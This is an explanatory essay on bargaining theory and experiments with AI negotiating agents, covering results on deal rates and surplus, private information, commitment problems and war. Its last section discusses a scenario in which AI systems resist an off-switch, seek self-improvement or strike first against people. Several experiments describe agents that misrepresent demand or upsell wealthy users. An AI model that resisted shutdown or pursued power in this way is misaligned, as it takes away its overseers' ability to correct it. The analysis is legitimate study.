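| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | 35.1% | 49.6% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 34.1% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 24.3% | 57.6% |

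Sellers usually did better than buyers, probably because they named the first price. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its lowest acceptable price, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It then lowered its price quickly enough to close 95.6% of the possible deals. Bergemann and colleagues interpret this as price discrimination, since a seller that starts high and gradually lowers its price learns how much each buyer will pay. o3 took 88.4% of the surplus when selling to Gemini 2.5 Flash but 67.7% when selling to another copy of itself.

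Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest and stopped earliest as a buyer, yet it closed the smallest share of possible deals, at 86.4%. A strong agent could also push its opponent into accepting a loss. When no price could suit both sides, GPT-4.1 still sold to o3 below its own limit in 11.5% of cases. The experiment can't establish which habits caused the better results, because it tested only five models and they differ in many ways.

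Bergemann and colleagues also trained two small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family on examples of a stronger model negotiating. This roughly doubled the share of the surplus they took, but they closed fewer deals in six of the eight combinations of model, role and opponent. When the larger model sold to GPT-4.1, the share of possible deals it closed fell from 97.3% to 49.3%. A second round of training, which rewarded the models for the deals they made, restored the deal rate but lost most of the gain in surplus. The models received the same reward for walking away from a bad deal as for accepting it, which encouraged them to close.

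Developers have since replaced the five models in the tournament, but large differences remain among newer ones. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), models spent a simulated year running a business and bargaining with simulated suppliers. Claude Opus 4.7 kept 81% of the available bargaining range and Kimi K2.6 kept 60%. Accepting the first quote would have kept 50%. The gap between the best and worst models was about four times the gap between the easiest and hardest types of supplier.

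An agent may also be able to estimate a buyer's limit before any haggling starts. The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds* describes a preprint, not yet peer reviewed, in which researchers from Cisco and Carnegie Mellon University gave 13 models the profiles of fictional users. Eight of the models recommended more expensive products to richer users. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, recommended flights that cost $175 more on average for wealthy users even when it could open only two of a user's emails. These agents were supposed to be helping the buyer, and a seller's agent with the same information would have a stronger reason to use it.

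### Project Deal

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (April 2026), AI agents traded people's real belongings on their behalf, whereas most experiments on AI negotiators use imaginary goods. The AI company recruited 69 employees at its San Francisco office in December 2025, each with $100 to spend. Its model Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals on the office messaging system without consulting anyone.

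Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, meaning that people later met to exchange the goods. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items.

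In the mixed markets, participants completed about two more deals on average when they had Opus. Anthropic also compared the prices of 161 items that sold in at least two of the four markets. An Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median item cost $12, so these differences are substantial. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

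Persuasive talk may not explain all of the Opus agents' advantage. An Opus agent offered a lab-grown ruby for $60, and several interested buyers bid the price up to $65. A Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and came down to $35. Competing buyers improved the Opus seller's alternatives, as in the bicycle example. Anthropic warns that if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities, the price comparison might overstate how much they gained from bargaining over a given deal.

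Some participants asked for a friendly agent and others for a tough one, including one who told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". The agents followed other instructions faithfully, such as one to talk like an exasperated cowboy, but Anthropic found no statistically significant effect of aggressive instructions on the chance of a sale, the selling price or the price paid. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but the higher prices they had asked for in their interviews explained almost all of the difference. Anthropic did not assign the instructions at random, and the experiment was small enough that it could have missed a modest effect.

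Participants did not seem to notice when they had the weaker agent. They rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. The average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. Twenty-eight participants had Opus in one of the mixed markets and Haiku in the other. After seeing the results of all four markets, 17 of them preferred what Opus had bought and sold for them and 11 preferred Haiku's results, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People normally have less to compare, because they see the price their agent accepted but not the price a better agent would have obtained.

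The participants were volunteers from an AI company who traded with their colleagues, and one wanted his agent to be nice so that he wouldn't get a reputation as a haggler. Strangers or competing companies might bargain much harder. Both models now have successors, which still differ greatly in at least one kind of shopping. Slobodan Manic of the publication No Hacks tested nine models on invented shop listings that included fake bargains. According to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты покупают поддельные скидки в 37% случаев* (2026), Opus 5.5 bought none of the fakes in 360 attempts, while Haiku 5.5 bought 216. The models chose products but didn't haggle, so the test doesn't show that the price gap in Project Deal has lasted.

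### Unequal agents

Weaker agents tend to get worse terms in other studies too, but the size of the disadvantage varies. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Zhu, Sun and colleagues had agents negotiate the prices of real consumer products. Stanford HAI's article about their work, *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, reports that buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more than they would have with an agent as capable as the seller's. By comparison, the $2.45 difference in Project Deal was about 12% of the average price.

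However, a more capable model does not always get the larger share. When two copies of the same model negotiated in Liang and Xu's experiment, buyers got on average 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Alibaba's best model is highly capable, but it kept only 27% when it sold to the other companies' best models. A firm that uses one model for both buying and selling may therefore do well in one role and badly in the other.

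Instructions can also matter more than Project Deal suggests. Anthropic notes that its result is in tension with work by Imas, Lee and Misra, who found that how people instruct their agents affects the outcome. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology held a competition in which people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. GlobeNewswire's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports that warm agents consistently did better than cold ones across more than 180,000 negotiations. One agent, whose instructions called for "ruthless tactics", struggled to gain much for itself because other agents often walked away. A more successful agent had instructions to build rapport like a therapist and use what it learned to get as much value as possible.

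This is consistent with the success of o3's high opening prices, because o3 came down to close the deal, whereas the ruthless agent often drove its counterparts away. Participants in the competition worked hard on their instructions, while those in Project Deal gave a few preferences in a short interview. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a later experiment in which agents traded books, the choice of model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

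Much of the benefit of a better negotiator comes at the other side's expense. In Project Deal, Opus sellers received an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers but only $18.63 from Opus buyers. Each side has a reason to pay for a better agent, but if both do, much of the advantage cancels out. Better agents can also create more surplus, so the money isn't necessarily wasted. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the weakest group of models achieved 91.0% of the possible surplus, before counting losses from delay, and the strongest achieved 98.9%. The weakest group also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest never did.

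According to The Insider's *Anthropic научит ИИ-агентов самостоятельно заключать сделки и разрешать споры с компаниями*, Michelle Vaccaro, who led the negotiation competition, thinks agents could give professional negotiating skill to people who can't afford a specialist. She also thinks they could increase inequality if mainly wealthy people have the strongest models. Giving everyone the same model would not make their bargaining positions equal. A tenant who has to move by Friday would still be less able to wait than a landlord with savings and three other applicants.

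## What one side knows and the other cannot check

Nash's and Rubinstein's models assume that the factory owner knows how much the noise harms the neighbour, and that the neighbour knows the price of a silencer. In practice, each may know only their own figure. Their agents can exchange many messages at almost no cost, but each side has a reason to mislead the other.

Suppose the agents agree to set the price halfway between the loss the neighbour reports and the cost the owner reports. If both are honest, they report 100 and 65, and the price is 82.50. If the neighbour's agent claims a loss of only 80, the price falls to 72.50. If the owner's agent claims a cost of 85 while the neighbour's is honest, the price rises to 92.50. But if both make these claims, the reported loss is below the reported cost, so there is no deal, the noise continues, and the neighbour and the owner lose a combined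 surplus of 35.

More talking does not solve this, because a neighbour who really loses 80 can send the same messages as one who loses 100 but pretends to lose 80 to get a lower price. Each side weighs the chance of a better price against the risk of losing the deal, but ignores what the other side would lose if it fell through.

### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

A cleverer procedure might seem able to remove the temptation to lie. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no procedure can do so and still be fully efficient under the following conditions:

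- One seller has a single item that one buyer wants, and they cannot divide it.
- Each side knows what the item is worth to itself but not what it is worth to the other. The two values are independent, so knowing one gives no clue about the other.
- Each value can fall anywhere within a known range, and the two ranges overlap, so a sale may or may not be worthwhile.
- Both sides care only about their average gain in money. They do not mind risk, and an extra dollar matters equally to them whatever price they pay.
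- Each side does as well for itself as it can, given how the other behaves.
- Either side can stay out if, knowing its own value, it expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider adds money to the deal.

Under these conditions, no way of bargaining can ensure that the item is sold if and only if the buyer values it more than the seller does. The theorem holds even if the two sides can exchange unlimited messages at no cost, so faster or cheaper communication does not remove this limit.

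The proof covers even procedures that nobody has invented yet. For any form of negotiation, a confidential mediator could ask each side for its value and then carry out the strategies that the two sides would have followed. If a side could gain by lying to the mediator, it could also have gained in the original negotiation by acting as if its value were different. A mediator to whom both sides report honestly can therefore produce any result that negotiators can reach. Economists call this the revelation principle. Because of it, Myerson and Satterthwaite only had to show that no such mediator can be fully efficient.

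This also rules out a technical remedy in which two agents submit their limits to secure software that reveals only whether a deal is possible and at what price. The software would keep the limits secret, but it is just another mediator, and each side would still have a reason to give it a false limit.

An outsider can give both sides a reason to report honestly by subsidising the deal. Suppose the neighbour pays whatever cost the owner reports, and the owner receives whatever loss the neighbour reports. Neither side can improve its own price by lying, because its report affects only the other side's price and whether the deal goes ahead. But the neighbour pays 65 and the owner receives 100, so the outsider has to add 35, which is the whole surplus. The outsider could try to recover the money through entry fees, but people who expected to gain little would then stay away.

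Many everyday deals do not meet the conditions. If everyone knows that a silencer costs between 60 and 70 and that the noise costs the neighbour between 90 and 110, both sides will always accept a fixed price of 80. Myerson and Satterthwaite give another exception, where the item is worth either 1 or 4 to the seller and either 0 or 3 to the buyer. A fixed price of 2 then produces a sale exactly when there is something to gain. That price is no longer fully efficient if there is even a small chance of values in between.

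In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia relax the assumption about money and find that two parties can trade efficiently if they dislike risk enough, or if paying a high price changes how much they value the item. Their result is more likely to matter for the sale of a house than for a delivery truck's $3 fee.

It can also help if the parties agree to a procedure before they know their own values. Myerson and Satterthwaite mention earlier work by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, who designed efficient procedures that need no subsidy but leave some people expecting to lose once they know their values. Two firms that often deal with each other might accept such a procedure in advance because they expect the gains to outweigh the losses over time. They would then need a way to stop each other from leaving whenever a deal looked bad.

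Competition reduces the problem too. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* lists several results in which trade approaches full efficiency as the number of buyers and sellers grows. Satterthwaite, Williams and Zachariadis (2015) found that in one type of auction, strategic bidding did little harm to efficiency even in small markets. Agents could therefore reduce the damage from private information by making it easier to find partners, though this would not help a factory with only one neighbour.

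### How much two secretive traders lose

In the standard example, the buyer's value and the seller's cost are each equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. A sale is worthwhile in half of all cases. If every worthwhile sale took place, the average gain over all cases would be 1/6. Myerson and Satterthwaite calculate that achieving this would require a subsidy of at least 1/6, which is as large as the average gain itself.

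In *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983), the economists Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed a simple procedure in which the buyer and seller submit sealed offers at the same time. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's asking price, they trade at the price halfway between the two. Otherwise there is no sale.

In one equilibrium, both sides follow linear rules. The seller asks for 2*c*/3 + 1/4 and the buyer bids 2*v*/3 + 1/12, so the buyer's bids are spread evenly between 1/12 and 3/4. If the seller slightly raises the asking price *a*, the sale price rises by half as much whenever the bid is above *a*, and the chance of this is proportional to 3/4 − *a*. But the seller loses the sale, and the gain of *a* − *c*, if the bid falls between the old and new asking prices. The two effects balance when *a* − *c* = (3/4 − *a*)/2, which gives *a* = 2*c*/3 +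 1/4. The same reasoning from the buyer's side gives the rule for bids.

A sale takes place when 2*v*/3 + 1/12 is at least 2*c*/3 + 1/4, which simplifies to *v* − *c* ≥ 1/4. The buyer and seller therefore miss every deal that would gain them less than 1/4. If *x* is the gap between value and cost, the probability density of a positive gap is 1 − *x*. The average gain is the integral of *x*(1 − *x*) from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64, or about 84% of the possible 1/6. The missed deals make up 44% of worthwhile deals but only 16% of the possible gains, because they are the smallest.

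Now suppose that the silencer's cost and the neighbour's loss can each be anything from 0 to 100. An owner whose silencer costs 65 asks for 68.33. A neighbour who loses 100 bids 75, and they agree on 71.67. A neighbour who loses 80 bids 61.67, so there is no deal, even though the silencer would produce a surplus of 15.

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other procedure does better on average in this example, so 84% is the most that any two strategic bargainers can achieve. However, *Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989) describes infinitely many other equilibria of the same game, with efficiency ranging from this maximum down to zero. People seem to avoid the least efficient ones. In eight experiments reported in *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*, participants captured a large part of the gains and behaved roughly as the linear rules predict.

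The two sides can do almost as well without haggling. In the standard example, if the price is fixed at 1/2 and each side says yes or no, they trade when the buyer's value is above 1/2 and the seller's cost is below it. The average gain is 1/8, or 75% of the maximum, and the best possible negotiation would add only nine percentage points. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee 2007) shows more generally that private information prevents at most half of the possible gains when the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

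### Sellers who cannot refuse to bargain again

With sealed offers, the two sides get only one attempt, but agents could easily try again. If the owner asked for 68.33 and the neighbour bid 61.67, another round might lead to a deal. However, if both sides expect another round, they will make different offers in the first one.

Coase considered a similar problem in 1972. A seller wants to charge keen customers a high price and then charge everybody else a lower one, but the keen customers expect the lower price and wait for it. The Coase conjecture is that a seller who can change the price instantly cannot get a high one.

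Suppose the contractor who soundproofs flats at a cost of $65 each still cannot tell customers apart, but now a quarter of them would pay up to $100 and the rest up to $70. If the contractor could promise never to cut the price, the best price would be $100. Only the keen customers would buy, and profit would average $8.75 across all customers. A price of $70 would attract everybody but earn only $5 per customer.

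Without such a promise, once the contractor has sold to the keen customers at $100, its obvious next step is to offer everyone else a price of $70. A keen customer who expects this could gain $30 by waiting. If a gain at the next price is worth only *d* times as much as the same gain today, waiting is worth 30*d*, so the customer will accept a first price of at most 100 − 30*d*. The table assumes the contractor discounts later profits in the same way.

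| Loss from waiting for the next price | First price | Average profit | Extra profit from being able to refuse a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $82 | $6.50 | $2.25 |
| 20% | $76 | $5.75 | $3.00 |
| Almost nothing | Just over $70 | Just over $5 | Almost $3.75 |

If the contractor's agent can change its price every second, customers lose almost nothing by waiting, and the price falls to about $70 immediately. So the faster the bargaining, the more the contractor gains from being able to refuse to bargain again, for example by using an agent that cannot lower its price.

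Such a refusal would help the contractor but waste some of the surplus. When everyone buys at about $70, the surplus averages $12.50 per customer. If the contractor holds the price at $100, it averages $8.75, because three-quarters of the customers go without soundproofing they value more than it costs. In this example, speed alone makes the outcome more efficient, while a binding promise to hold the price would make it less efficient.

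The conjecture is less reassuring when both sides have secrets. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* models a negotiation that may continue indefinitely because neither side can commit to walking away. Those who expect large gains settle sooner than those with less to gain. Waiting is therefore evidence of having less to gain, because someone who badly wants the deal loses more by waiting. The more uncertain the two sides are about each other, the more they lose. Sending offers faster would not remove this delay, since waiting shows that a buyer is reluctant only if an eager buyer would lose something by waiting as long.

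### Proof instead of claims

AI agents might be able to prove some facts instead of just asserting them. A seller's agent could show a signed service record, and a buyer's agent could show a bank statement. Even if an agent withheld such proof, the other side could treat its silence as bad news.

Suppose a used laptop is worth $400, $300, $200 or $100, depending on the state of its battery, and every owner has a diagnostic report that is impossible to fake. If all the owners withheld their reports, buyers would pay the average value of $250. The owners of $400 and $300 laptops would do better to show theirs. Buyers would then expect a laptop without a report to be worth $150 on average, so the owners of $200 laptops would show theirs too. Only the owners of $100 laptops would still have nothing to gain from showing a report, so buyers would infer that any laptop without one was worth $100.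 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom developed this "unravelling" argument separately in 1981.

It depends on buyers knowing that the proof exists. If half of the owners have no report, an owner who keeps quiet may not have one. Buyers would then pay about $217 for a laptop without a report, so an owner whose report proved that a laptop was worth $200 would prefer to hide it. Buyers also have to be suspicious enough to draw the right conclusion from silence. Agents could help by making it normal and nearly free to fetch signed records, which would leave owners fewer excuses for not having a report.

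But it is much easier to produce a record of the battery's condition than of what someone wants. The neighbour's agent can prove how loud the factory is, but it has no document that shows how much quiet is worth to the neighbour. The agent could show the owner its instructions, including an order to pay no more than 80. If the neighbour knows in advance that the agent will reveal them, the neighbour can write a lower limit than the true one. Secure hardware might prove that the instructions are authentic, but not that the limit in them is the neighbour's true limit. If the agent cannot depart from the instructions, they may still get the neighbour a better price, because they bind the neighbour to the stated limit.

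Other facts are easy to prove, but revealing them can lead to a worse deal. An owner who shows an invoice for 65 may get an offer of 66. A tenant who proves they can afford the rent may also reveal that they could pay more. Unravelling can force people to disclose even when they would prefer that nobody did. If the contractor's less keen customers can prove they would pay only $70, the contractor can conclude that those who stay silent would pay $100. Everyone then gets soundproofing, but the contractor can charge each customer close to their limit.

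An inventor who describes an idea to prove its value may have nothing left to sell. A government that reveals its military plans to prove its strength may lose the advantage they gave it, and this risk is one reason private information can contribute to war. Programs that can inspect each other might disclose such facts only on condition that the other side does not exploit them, but that requires a binding agreement, which disclosure alone does not provide.

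### Language models with secret limits

The tournament that Bergemann and colleagues reported in April 2026 included cases where some price could suit both sides and cases where none could, so it also tested whether agents could find out which kind they faced. The five models, all released in 2025, closed between 86.4% and 98.0% of the possible deals, depending on the model and its role. When no deal was possible, they nearly always walked away. On average, each model accepted a loss in at most 2.3% of these cases as a seller and 0.4% as a buyer.

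These deal rates don't contradict the theorem, although they are far higher than the 56% of worthwhile deals that strategic traders complete in the standard example. The agents may not have bargained as shrewdly as the theorem assumes, and their task was easier. Bergemann and colleagues drew each seller's limit from a range of 60% to 90% of the product's lowest recorded price, which either agent could look up. A fixed price at 90% of that lowest price would therefore have suited every seller. For a product whose lowest price was half its highest, it would also have suited the buyer in about 89% of the possible deals.

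Their training experiment shows the risk of holding out for better terms when the other side's limit is secret. Learning to demand more made the larger of their two Qwen3 models lose about half of its possible sales to GPT-4.1. The second round of training, which rewarded closing deals, instead made the smaller model more likely to accept a loss. When it was selling to OpenAI's o3-mini and no deal could suit both sides, it sold at a loss in 6.5% of cases, up from 0.25% after the first round.

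Liang and Xu's supply-chain experiment, published in summer 2026, compared language models with a calculated equilibrium. The buyer knew whether to expect demand of about 80 units or about 40, while the seller knew only that the two were equally likely. Each unit cost $30 to make and sold for $60 in shops. A buyer who expects to sell 80 units has a reason to pretend it expects only 40, because the seller may then settle for less.

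In the calculated equilibrium, the seller quickly learns the buyer's level of demand. A buyer who moves first reveals it by the quantity it asks for, and the seller accepts at once. A seller who moves first offers a contract that only a high-demand buyer will take, and a low-demand buyer replies with a smaller order. The nine language models, which ranged from GPT-4o mini (2024) to GPT-5.2 (December 2025), were less direct. Models that moved first as sellers proposed an average of 60.5 units, almost exactly halfway between the two levels of demand, instead of an offer designed to separate the two types of buyer.

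Liang and Xu also classified the agents' reasoning. Low-demand buyers tried to signal their true situation in 64.7% of their turns on average, compared with 21.9% for high-demand buyers. High-demand buyers pretended to have low demand in 13.8% of their turns, while low-demand buyers almost never did. Theory predicts this general pattern, but the models pretended least when the buyer was impatient, which is when a buyer in equilibrium has the most reason to pretend.

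Together, the models captured 95.4% of the possible surplus before counting delay. Poor contract terms accounted for 63% of the shortfall, failed negotiations for 24% and loss-making agreements for the rest. When Liang and Xu deducted the cost of delay, the models' share fell to 66.2%, compared with 96.4% in the equilibrium. That deduction assumes each extra round is expensive, but a round between real agents might take seconds. The setting was also relatively easy because some contract was profitable for both sides at either level of demand. The agents therefore never had to find out whether a deal was possible.

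The models also divided the surplus more evenly than the theory predicts. When the seller was much more patient, the buyer got 40.2% of the surplus, compared with about 13% in equilibrium. When the buyer was much more patient, it got 70.9%, compared with about 91% in equilibrium.

People took part in a third experiment, reported in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), in which groups of three traded coloured chips. Each player started with ten chips of each colour. Green chips were worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player had a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 for every other colour. The players took turns proposing trades, such as four red chips for three green ones, for a total of nine proposals, and could not otherwise talk. If both other players accepted, one of them, picked at random, made the trade.

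The 216 human participants, recruited online in the United States, earned real money from their gains. Qian and colleagues then repeated the games with groups of language models and groups of Bayesian agents. A Bayesian agent is a program that keeps a list of the values the other players might have, with a probability for each. It proposes the trade with the highest expected gain, then rules out values inconsistent with the replies. The language models were GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from May 2024.

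The table shows what share of the maximum surplus each type of group captured. That maximum assumes a planner who knows everyone's values, so no real group could expect to reach it.

| Players | Two colours | Three colours | Four colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian agents | 74% | 80% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 62% | 54% |
| Humans | 60% | 59% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 42% | 37% |

The differences between GPT-4o's results and the humans' were small enough to be due to chance, but the two traded differently. In the three-colour game, GPT-4o's successful proposals offered an average of 1.77 chips for each one requested and gained it $0.44. The humans usually proposed roughly equal swaps, which gained them $1.21. GPT-4o's generous offers got accepted, but they often gave away chips it could have used for a better trade later. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they gave and were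 often refused, yet they gained $3.17 from each successful proposal.

Both language models are now old, although newer ones don't necessarily do better. Qian and colleagues also tried two smaller models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, which mostly proposed one-for-one chip swaps and captured less of the surplus than GPT-4o. None of the groups mixed humans with software, so the results don't show how much a generous language model would lose to a tougher opponent.

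The Bayesian agents' success also depended on each of them accepting any trade that left it better off. They assumed that the others would do the same, so a refusal gave them reliable information about a player's values. A more cunning player could refuse a slightly profitable trade to make its chips seem more valuable to it than they were. The Bayesian agents would be misled and make it a better offer.

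## Why costless negotiation does not make promises binding

A deal can fail even when neither side has secrets. Suppose the factory owner and the neighbour know each other's figures exactly, and their agents settle within a second on a price of 82.50 for the silencer. The neighbour still won't pay first if nothing stops the owner from taking the money and continuing to make the noise. The agents have made the agreement quick and easy to reach, but the owner gains just as much by breaking it.

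A commitment problem arises when two sides do not make a deal that would benefit both, because at least one of them would later gain by breaking it. This can happen even when they understand each other perfectly. Its two main forms occur when one side has to pay first and when bargaining power is about to shift.

### Paying first

Suppose the neighbour promises 82.50 and the owner, relying on this, orders a silencer made to fit his machine. It costs him 65 and has a scrap value of 10. Once he has it, the neighbour's agent reopens the negotiation. The 65 is already spent, so the two sides are now dividing 90, the neighbour's loss from the noise minus the scrap value. Nash's solution splits this equally, which gives a price of 55. Even with an equal split, the owner loses 10 instead of gaining the 17.50 he was promised. Economists call this hold-up, and an owner who expects it won't order the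 silencer.

Cheap negotiation can make hold-up worse. The neighbour gains 27.50 by reopening the deal. If another round of talks cost the neighbour 40, the original price would stand, but if it costs only 5, the neighbour has good reason to try. Some agreements have probably lasted only because changing them was too much trouble.

Easy negotiation also makes it practical to break a deal into small pieces. If the owner can rent a silencer by the week, the neighbour can pay by the week, and neither risks more than a week's money. This works less well when one side has to hand over something large at the start. A publisher that gives an AI developer its archive in return for ten yearly payments loses most of its leverage once the developer has trained a model on the archive.

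The publisher can at least sue, but governments have no court above them, so political scientists who study war have analysed the commitment problem closely. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) compares a peace settlement to arbitration between two firms. Both firms save money by taking a dispute to an arbitrator instead of a court, but only if the loser has to accept the ruling.

### Fearon's puzzle about war

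War destroys lives and property, and both sides know this before they start. They could avoid the destruction by agreeing on roughly the division that a war would probably produce. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach such an agreement.

In his example, two states are dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each state $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each on average, and both would prefer any division that gives each more than $30. More generally, if state A would win with probability *p*, and war would cost A *a* and the other state *b*, as shares of the prize, then any share for A between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b* is better for both than fighting. This range exists because war is costly, and it widens as the costs rise.

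Given this result, the lack of a world government to prevent war cannot alone explain why states fight, and neither can a state's expectation that it will gain more from a war than it would lose. These familiar explanations don't show why the two sides fail to choose a settlement that would leave both better off. Fearon accepts three explanations for this failure.

The first is private information, combined with a reason to misrepresent it. In 1904 Russia's leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had far better intelligence about both armies, but it could not convince Russia of its strength without giving away its plans.

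The second is the commitment problem. The third is that the two sides may be fighting over something they cannot divide, such as a throne. Fearon finds this the least convincing, since states can usually add money or concessions on other matters, and even Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell argues that indivisibility is itself a commitment problem. If the $100 were a single object, tossing a coin for it would be worth $50 to each side, compared with $30 for war. But the loser would get nothing by accepting the result and could still expect $30 from a war, so it would have a reason to fight.

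Powell also doubts that secrets can explain very long wars. He cites a count in which 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. After a few years of fighting, each side usually has a good idea of the other's strength and determination, so if secrecy were the only obstacle, they should be able to settle by then.

### When power is about to shift

Suppose two states, A and B, have to divide a resource that will yield 10 today and 90 later. A war would cost each side 10, and the winner would take all of the resource's remaining yield. B would win a war today with probability 0.5, but A is growing stronger, and B would win a later war with probability only 0.2. Both sides know all of these numbers.

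A war today gives each side half of 100, minus 10, which is 40. A later war would give A 0.8 × 90 − 10, or 62, and B only 8. Once A is strong, it will therefore never settle for less than 62 of the remaining 90, so it will concede at most 28. Even if A also hands over the full 10 available today, B can count on no more than 38 in peace. B fights today because war gives it 40.

| Outcome | A gets | B gets |
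|---|---|---|
| War today | 40 | 40 |
| Peace, with A later conceding the most it ever would | 62 | 38 |
| Peace, with A later conceding the least B would accept | 82 | 18 |
| A binding 55–45 split | 55 | 45 |

The binding split would be better than war for both sides. To carry it out, A could hand over 10 today and 35 later. But when the 35 is due, A would keep 55 by handing it over, 62 by fighting, and 82 if it offered B only 8 and B gave in. A would therefore be better off breaking its promise later, even if it is sincere today.

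Free communication changes none of these numbers. However many drafts the two states' agents exchange, war today is still worth 40 to B, while the best peace it can rely on is worth 38. The agents can easily find the 55–45 split, or any other division that both sides would prefer to war, but they cannot give A an incentive to make its later payment.

Powell's general condition for this kind of breakdown is that the shift in power has to be larger than the surplus that peace creates. Here, peace saves the 20 that a war would cost the two sides, but the amount A can secure by fighting rises by 22, from 40 to 62. For two very patient states that divide a steady flow of income, the condition depends only on how far B's chance of winning falls and how much a war destroys. If war destroys a fifth of the income, B fights when its chance of winning is about to fall by more than 25 percentage points.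 If war destroys half, no fall is large enough to make B fight.

These thresholds assume that A concedes as much as it ever would. If A instead offers B the bare minimum once A is strong, then in the original example B would fight even if its chance of winning were going to fall only from 50% to 44%.

The speed of the change matters as well as its size. Suppose that 10 of the later 90 arrives next year and the other 80 the year after. If B's chance of winning drops to 0.2 by next year, B still fights today. But if it falls to 0.35 next year and reaches 0.2 only in the final year, A would concede at most 10 now, 10 next year and 26 in the final year, for a total of 46, which is enough for B to wait. A gradual shift gives A time to compensate B before A becomes strong enough to refuse.

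An advantage from attacking first has a similar effect, because whoever strikes suddenly becomes stronger. If the attacker in Fearon's example won with probability 0.75, a surprise attack would be worth $55 to either side, and no division of $100 gives both that much.

Fearon concludes from this kind of model that the declining state fights to avoid the peace it would have to accept once its rival was stronger, even if it does not fear a later attack. It doesn't need to think its rival is unusually greedy or dishonest either, since almost anyone in the rival's position would gain by asking for more.

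German leaders in 1914 feared Russia's growing power, and Fearon thinks this made them more willing to risk war. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced that promise once Russia grew stronger. Still, he doubts that fear of decline alone caused the war. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, which suggests they also misjudged what it was willing to fight for.

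### Rapid gains in AI capability

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's account to a possible conflict between people and AI systems. He considers systems that have roughly human-level power, can reason strategically and have goals that conflict with ours. Most conflicts of interest do not end in violence, and he does not assume that this one would. But he expects the usual obstacles to a settlement to be especially severe, partly because he thinks the power of AI systems would keep growing.

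He gives three reasons to expect a shift in power. AI models have improved predictably as developers used more data and computing power. Some abilities have appeared abruptly as models grew. And AI systems may help to design their successors, so that each improvement speeds up the next. The last two are the most worrying, because a sudden jump leaves no time for compensation in stages. People might then have reason to attack early, and AI systems that expected an attack might have reason to strike first.

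Some compromises would shift power between the two sides. People might want AI systems to accept an off-switch, while the systems might want permission to improve themselves. A system that accepted the switch would have much less to bargain with in any later dispute, and people would be in a weaker position at the next negotiation if they allowed even limited self-improvement. Fearon describes the same problem with strategic territory. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands to the Soviet Union, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more.

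A similar problem could arise between governments. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers what might happen if the United States seemed about to develop AI that would let it overpower its rivals. Those rivals might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war, unless they believed an American promise not to threaten their survival. Private assurances would do little to persuade them, because a government that intended to break its promise would give the same assurances.

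Spending money to show good faith might not help either. A government that planned to dominate its rivals would gain more from keeping them calm than a government with no such plan, so it would be willing to pay at least as much. Patell and Guest add that intentions can change. A government might make its promise sincerely and then be replaced, or find domination more attractive once it was within reach.

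How much AI would shift military power is much less certain than how quickly its abilities improve. Goldstein himself says there is no obvious way to turn a test score into a chance of winning a war, so a sudden jump in the score may mean little or no change in power. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note the objection that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they have much effect. They also cite more recent work by Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against an AI far more capable than people.

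History also gives some reason for doubt. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, describe economic shifts large and rapid enough to cause preventive wars as exceedingly rare. AI could be an exception, but rapid progress in software alone does not show that it will be. Even a mistaken fear of such a shift can be enough to cause a war, because B decides whether to fight based on the shift it expects. Rendall and colleagues warn that unjustified worries about a first strike could make governments quick to use force in a crisis.

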